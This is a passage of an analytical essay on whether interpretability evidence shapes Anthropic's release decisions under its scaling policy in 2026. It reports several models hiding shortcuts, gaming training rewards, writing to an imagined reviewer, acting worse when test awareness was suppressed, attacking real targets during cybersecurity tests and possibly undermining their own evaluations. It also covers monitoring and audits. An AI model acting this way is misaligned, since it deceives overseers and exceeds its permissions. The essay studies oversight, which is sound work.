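| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the release, based partly on the update | Inferred from the policy |
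| Release | Anthropic offers the model to certain customers but not to the general public | Documented |

In the overview of the update, Anthropic refers to "active obfuscation in rare cases with previous versions of the model". Someone could have written this from the transcripts alone, but the activations added evidence against an innocent explanation.

Even if the officers fully accepted this evidence, it might not have changed their decision. The company's main question was whether Mythos Preview had coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic believed that the model had no such goals and that it took improper actions to complete difficult tasks. On this view, a model that knowingly hides a shortcut is a problem, but a much smaller one than a model secretly pursuing its own goal.

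The approval step is an inference because the rule about the two officers applies to Risk Reports, and this was an update about a single model. Version 3.1 of the policy was in force at the time, and the officers' role was probably the same as it is now, since Anthropic lists no change to that role in later versions.

### How much weight does the internal evidence carry?

Anthropic wrote its first full report on sabotage risk in 2025, as practice for the affirmative case. Bowman and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4's autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Their summary cites the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the company's safeguards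 as grounds for these conclusions, but doesn't mention interpretability. No release depended on the report, which Anthropic (2025) called "not currently load-bearing" because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman explains how the team built the argument. The team listed the critical actions a model would have to take on the way to a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights. Then they asked what evidence they had about each one, which produced a few dozen small claims. In an argument like this, one interpretability result can strengthen a claim or two, but the conclusion is unlikely to depend on it.

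By February 2026, interpretability had its own section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which makes four main claims about Claude Opus 4.6. Two concern the pre-release audit, stating that it found no dangerous coherent goals and that the model couldn't have undermined it. "Exploratory interpretability investigations" is one of seven headings under the second audit claim, alongside headings on evaluation awareness, written reasoning and tests with deliberately misaligned models. The section takes up about one of the report's 102 pages. The white-box work therefore serves mainly to check whether the behavioural tests can be trusted.

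Nanda's point about clean results applies here. If the other six kinds of evidence already leave little chance that the model has fooled the audit, a white-box search that finds nothing probably wouldn't change the risk rating, but one that finds a problem could.

In the April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that behaves well for many months because it never risks being caught. Behavioural evidence would help little with such a model, so this is where white-box evidence should help most. But Anthropic's main argument is that earlier models were too bad at hiding things to follow this strategy without some revealing failures. It mentions its white-box investigations only as further reassurance.

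Monitoring covers much more of what models do. As thezvi describes the system in the August report, other Claude models screen much of the staff's use of Claude, including its written reasoning. Another filter then removes most false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records each week.

The August report also defines misalignment in a way that, in principle, makes interpretability central. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it was unethical or illegal. The company adds that this understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Most of its evidence about this risk still comes from outside the model.

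In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and thezvi reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the new rating as a downgrade of the company's February verdict. Anthropic thought its arguments about the models probably still supported "very low", so the incidents seem to have reduced its confidence in those arguments.

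The case for giving interpretability more weight is that the other evidence is getting weaker. The first claim in the August analysis is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the analysis's other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic supports it partly with tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down. By December, however, the interpretability team considered Mythos 5.2 much better at such reasoning than earlier Claude models.

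Written reasoning has also become less reliable as evidence. According to thezvi, the process that calculated Mythos Preview's reward accidentally had access to the model's reasoning in 5.1 per cent of training episodes. Training like this can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is honest. Anthropic believes this error substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model through its reasoning.

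Some capability tests no longer distinguish between the strongest models either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" about its assessment of Model 2 than about earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This makes it harder to argue that a model lacks a particular capability.

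### Internal review and dissent

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's risk reports internally. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, published a review of the 2025 report and had access to evidence that was not in it. The drafting and reviews led Bowman and colleagues to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and led Anthropic to change its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern.

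Under the current policy, an interpretability researcher who thinks a Risk Report misreads the white-box evidence can say so in the internal comments. The two officers receive those comments before they decide, and the board and the trust receive them afterwards. The comments are probably the most useful formal channel for scientific disagreement, but they don't give the researcher the right to delay or block a release.

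Since July, Anthropic has promised to share the full text of a report with at least 200 employees. Two hundred people would be just under 4 per cent of its staff as of September 2026. It previously promised the full text to everyone with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. The policy doesn't specify whether the 200 must include anyone from the interpretability team.

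Employees can also report possible breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must also be able to take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation for reporting, and it doesn't allow non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets staff make informal inquiries before filing a report.

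These protections are substantial, but they cover only breaches of the policy. The officers can release a model without a white-box result, or after reading a worrying result and judging the risk acceptable, without breaching it. A researcher could complain that the officers had skipped the internal comments, but not that they had given too little weight to evidence from the model's activations.

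### What outside reviewers have examined

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". The trust can request a review in other cases. It had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

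METR, the non-profit also investigating the cybersecurity incidents, has nevertheless reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In 2025, both METR and the Stress-Testing team agreed with the risk level Bowman and colleagues gave, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. A reviewer can reasonably do this when a conclusion has several independent supports. METR's agreement about the risk therefore does not mean it endorsed every piece of evidence, including any white-box evidence.

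Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic also shared its internal review and some results from internal monitoring for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of the February Risk Report.

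An outside review under the policy may come too late to affect the decision. The two officers normally approve the report before Anthropic gives it to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of giving it to those two bodies, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The company wants to move the review earlier but has not committed to this.

The reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions and can ask questions about it. The policy doesn't promise them access to the model's weights or activations, so they can judge whether Anthropic has reasoned well from its interpretability results but may have no way to check the results themselves. The company also commissions a third-party review about once a year, which checks whether it has followed its main procedures but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

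## Does the aim give interpretability researchers influence over releases?

Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can release a model without any white-box evidence, and the 2027 aim didn't change that. Any influence the aim gives interpretability researchers is therefore informal. Their results appear in all of Anthropic's recent system cards, but there is no public record of the company delaying a release because of something they found.

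### Staff, evidence and the power to stop

A team's influence over releases can take three forms: winning staff and computing for its work, supplying evidence that decision-makers use, and having the power to stop a release. A team can have one of these without the others. A well-funded team might write papers that nobody consults before a launch, while a single researcher with no authority over a decision might still change it with a striking result.

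A public aim seems most likely to help with recruiting and keeping staff. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks new recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. He doesn't mention interpretability, but researchers who joined Anthropic because of its interpretability work would notice if the company neglected it, and could leave for a competitor.

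In the essay that set the aim, Amodei said Anthropic would also try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. His example was mortgage assessments, where the law requires one. Sales could pay for more researchers and computing, but they would also give the company a reason to advertise its tools as reliable, and might draw people away from audits. Tools built for lenders might do little for the 2027 aim, because a lender needs to explain why it refused a particular customer, while an auditor is looking for a problem that nobody has noticed.

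The team's computing budget is not public. When Anthropic moved people to safety work in 2026, much of the effort went to security. In the spring, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security work took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. In November, the company said it would move more than 100 employees in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists their new areas as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Interpretability could come under alignment or monitoring, but it is not known how many of these people will work on it.

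Another change in November may help the team more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use, and they get a little more time to prepare their tools for it. But the rule restricts only that research, so the company could still release the model within those two weeks.

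As for the power to stop a release, the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the interpretability team none.

### From a public aim to a delayed release

The argument that the aim nevertheless gives researchers influence over releases has three steps:

1. Amodei has said publicly that interpretability should detect most problems, so employees, customers and critics expect internal evidence about each new model.
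2. Because people expect it, the two officers treat a worrying result, or a missing one, as a reason to wait.
3. If the officers are inclined to go ahead anyway, researchers can press the point, and the public aim makes them harder to ignore.

People who read system cards probably expect evidence from model internals by now, and somebody would ask why if the next card had no chapter on it. White-box analyses take up about 32 of the roughly 91 pages of the alignment assessment in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's Risk Report, published two months earlier, had about one page on interpretability.

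It is less clear that the aim created this expectation. Sonnet 4.5's auditors would have had to check whether the model recognized tests without saying so even if Amodei had never set a date, and natural language autoencoders then made such questions easier to investigate. Amodei isn't known to have repeated the aim since 2025, so the expectation now rests mostly on precedent and should last even if Anthropic misses the deadline.

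### What made Anthropic wait in 2026

Several times in 2026, Anthropic decided to hold back a model, its training or its use. These decisions are some evidence about whether the officers would treat a bad result as a reason to wait.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Known part played by white-box evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Discard three days of Mythos Preview's training | Signs of cheating in its code comments and replies | None |
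| February | Review Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal use | Possible damage to internal systems | Not stated |
| April | Offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Cyber capabilities | None as a stated reason |
| April | Freeze changes to training environments for about a month | Flawed environments and accidental training on written reasoning | None |
| Summer | Pause higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests | None in the decision, some in the later inquiry |
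| November | Delay the next model's pre-training to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | None stated |

The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up sales for safety. The model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic says it withheld the model from the public largely because of these abilities, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

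Amodei will therefore accept a long and expensive delay. But the reason for the delay was the model's usefulness to attackers, which testers can establish by giving it software to attack. The stated reasons don't include the features for concealment that researchers found in earlier versions.

In February, evidence of misalignment led Anthropic to change how it was training a model, Mythos Preview. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also added too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, changed the practice tasks and resumed training.

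The evidence was in the model's comments and replies, where anyone could read it. A finding from the model's internals might have led to the same decision if the researchers had trusted it, because discarding three days of training wastes much less work than discarding a finished model. The Mythos Preview system card includes sections on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning and on unstated awareness of graders in training transcripts, so the researchers already look for such signs at this stage. They may have a better chance of changing a model during training than just before its release.

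Even good evidence can be dismissed, though. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A warning from a natural language autoencoder would be even easier to dismiss, because these tools are known to invent details.

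The summer pause came after Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI was the first leading AI lab to reveal such a pause and Anthropic the second. Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape a training environment. Most training has resumed.

Interpretability had a small part in the inquiry that followed. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. For Mythos 5, much of the evidence came from its written reasoning. In this reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time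 without the context, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. Anthropic also edited parts of the transcript and reran the model. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm but mostly carried on. The interpretability analyses only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

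Anthropic most trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about its interpretability results. To prevent similar failures, it added behavioural tests to its pre-release audits, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These priorities are sensible given how the tools perform, but they also show that white-box evidence is far from determining whether a model is released.

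The November delay had even less visible connection to interpretability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that in its October registration statement Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and had explained it as protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei added alignment as a reason when he announced the delay on 30 November. He said no incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

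Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its progress is satisfactory. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic did change the start date of a training run, because a false statement in a registration document carries legal risk. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had already come out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic has also paused general releases until it is better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says the pause covers new frontier models in general, while Tech Trenches mentions only some newer models. Either way, the condition for ending the pause concerns what users do with a model, so white-box audits of the model's own intentions would not satisfy it.

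### Why no finding has stopped a release

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 despite the worrying white-box finding that both misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. In the closest known case of a white-box finding leading to a change, researchers traced Opus 4.6's habit of answering in Russian to faulty training data, but this isn't known to have affected the release date.

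Perhaps the officers don't give such findings enough weight, or perhaps the findings weren't serious enough to justify waiting. Suppose the officers would wait if they thought there was more than a 5 per cent chance of a serious problem, and that their other evidence puts the chance at 2 per cent. An internal finding that is twice as likely if the problem exists as if it doesn't raises the chance to

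0.02 × 2 / (0.02 × 2 + 0.98) ≈ 3.9 per cent

and the officers go ahead, although they have taken the finding fully into account. If the finding were ten times as likely, the chance would rise to about 17 per cent and they would wait. Most of the published findings resemble the weaker kind, because they come with several innocent explanations. The public record therefore can't show whether the officers would ignore a strong finding, since they aren't known to have received one.

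There is also no known case of Anthropic waiting for a missing result.

By the same reasoning, interpretability can make a release easier. In the earlier example of a tool that detects 60 per cent of deceptive models, a clean result lowered the chance of deception from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. Officers with a 5 per cent threshold would hold the release before that search and approve it afterwards. The team would have influenced the decision in favour of release, which is not the influence that people worried about AI usually have in mind. Approval is the right outcome if the tool is as good as the officers believe. If it detects only 10 per cent of deceptive models, the chance of deception is still about 9.5 per cent, and they should have waited.

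Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that models might interfere with their own evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). An assessment could then be too positive, and the company might deploy a model whose behaviour it can't adequately verify.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the cybersecurity incidents, the company acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". If Anthropic is right that all its recent system cards include white-box work, this auditing did too. The white-box work didn't prevent the release, though it may not have made it any easier.

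### Can researchers press the point?

A researcher who wanted to delay a release could remind Amodei of his aim, but it would be a weak argument. He attached no consequence to missing it, and an aim of detecting "most" problems doesn't imply that Anthropic should hold back a model until it has detected them. Amodei has since made a stronger statement. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote in November that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation for why Amodei expects to find out in time if he is wrong. Interpretability would be one way to find out, but Amodei hasn't said what result would change his mind.

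The researchers also work for the company whose models they audit, and many of them presumably own shares in it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared safety researchers at AI companies to "cigarette safety" researchers at a tobacco company. Others found such suspicion unfair to the people involved. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have published many unflattering results, including their newest tool's high rate of false statements, which is some evidence against the comparison. Another commenter criticised the team for not submitting its major papers to peer review. Peer review would give the officers and everyone else a better reason to trust results that are unwelcome to the company.

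These comments were replies to Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing team, who posts as evhub. He had asked what Anthropic should be doing differently, and said that one of his team's core responsibilities was to find mistakes the company might be making on safety. He said he probably wouldn't respond to the suggestions, to avoid revealing anything private. He also showed at least one other post to Anthropic before publishing it. Staff who speak in public are useful sources, but they can't tell outsiders everything they know about a disputed decision.

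Some commenters doubted that Hubinger's team would ever challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. One guessed that Anthropic acts as though there is only a small chance, perhaps 3 per cent, that its models are scheming (pursuing hidden goals while pretending to cooperate). Evidence that seriously undermined this view might substantially change the company's approach. White-box evidence, which comes from examining a model's internals, would be an obvious candidate because a competent schemer would behave well in tests.

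Another employee, Drake Thomas, worked on the Mythos Preview system card. In a discussion that thezvi quotes, Thomas says his first drafts were blunter about how far Anthropic's methods fall short of what superintelligence would require. He wasn't fully happy with the final wording and would have pushed for changes with more time. The published card still warns that the methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems. Thomas could help get a frank, if softened, warning into an official document, but it concerned future models rather than the one Anthropic was about to offer its partners.

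Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of AI companies, objected in response to the same card that developers respond to warning signs by training until the signs disappear, when they should stop until they understand the cause. Anthropic's February decision was somewhat better, because the company also changed the environments that had taught the model to cheat. But it didn't stop, and Soares would probably make the same objection to most cases where a white-box finding led only to more training.

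Staff can also act together or leave. In 2026, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Alberto credits the resignation and Coxon's post about it with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Such actions can put pressure on a company regardless of its policy, but a researcher can use resignation this way only once. Neither the letter nor the resignation is known to have concerned a white-box result, and no current or former member of the interpretability team has publicly described a dispute over a release.

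Researchers at a competitor apparently did stop a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The stated concern was unauthorised behaviour. Researchers with convincing behavioural evidence can therefore persuade a company to halt a release without a public aim for interpretability, perhaps more easily than they could with evidence from activations.

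Chris Olah's access to Amodei is the best reason to think that the interpretability team has more influence than its formal role suggests. Amodei calls him a friend and thanks him for comments on drafts of the essay that contains the aim. If Olah thought a finding was serious enough to delay a release, he could presumably go directly to Amodei, one of the two people who approve releases. That may give the team more influence than a longer chapter in a system card would. But this access depends on one person, who as a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's success, and there is no public record of him using it to delay anything.

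Researchers may have more influence if they object before a model exists. Another discussion on Hubinger's page concerned models that reason in activations instead of words. Under one proposal, a developer could build such a model if it could still monitor the model well enough, using interpretability or any other method. A commenter replied that disputes are hard to win once the model is trained, because people inside the company would argue over how to interpret the test results. A ban on the design would avoid that argument.

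Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now assesses how safe it is and how easy it is to monitor, according to Mathur. An objection at that stage would mean giving up a planned improvement rather than a finished model that customers are waiting for. Anthropic hasn't said whether interpretability researchers take part in these assessments.
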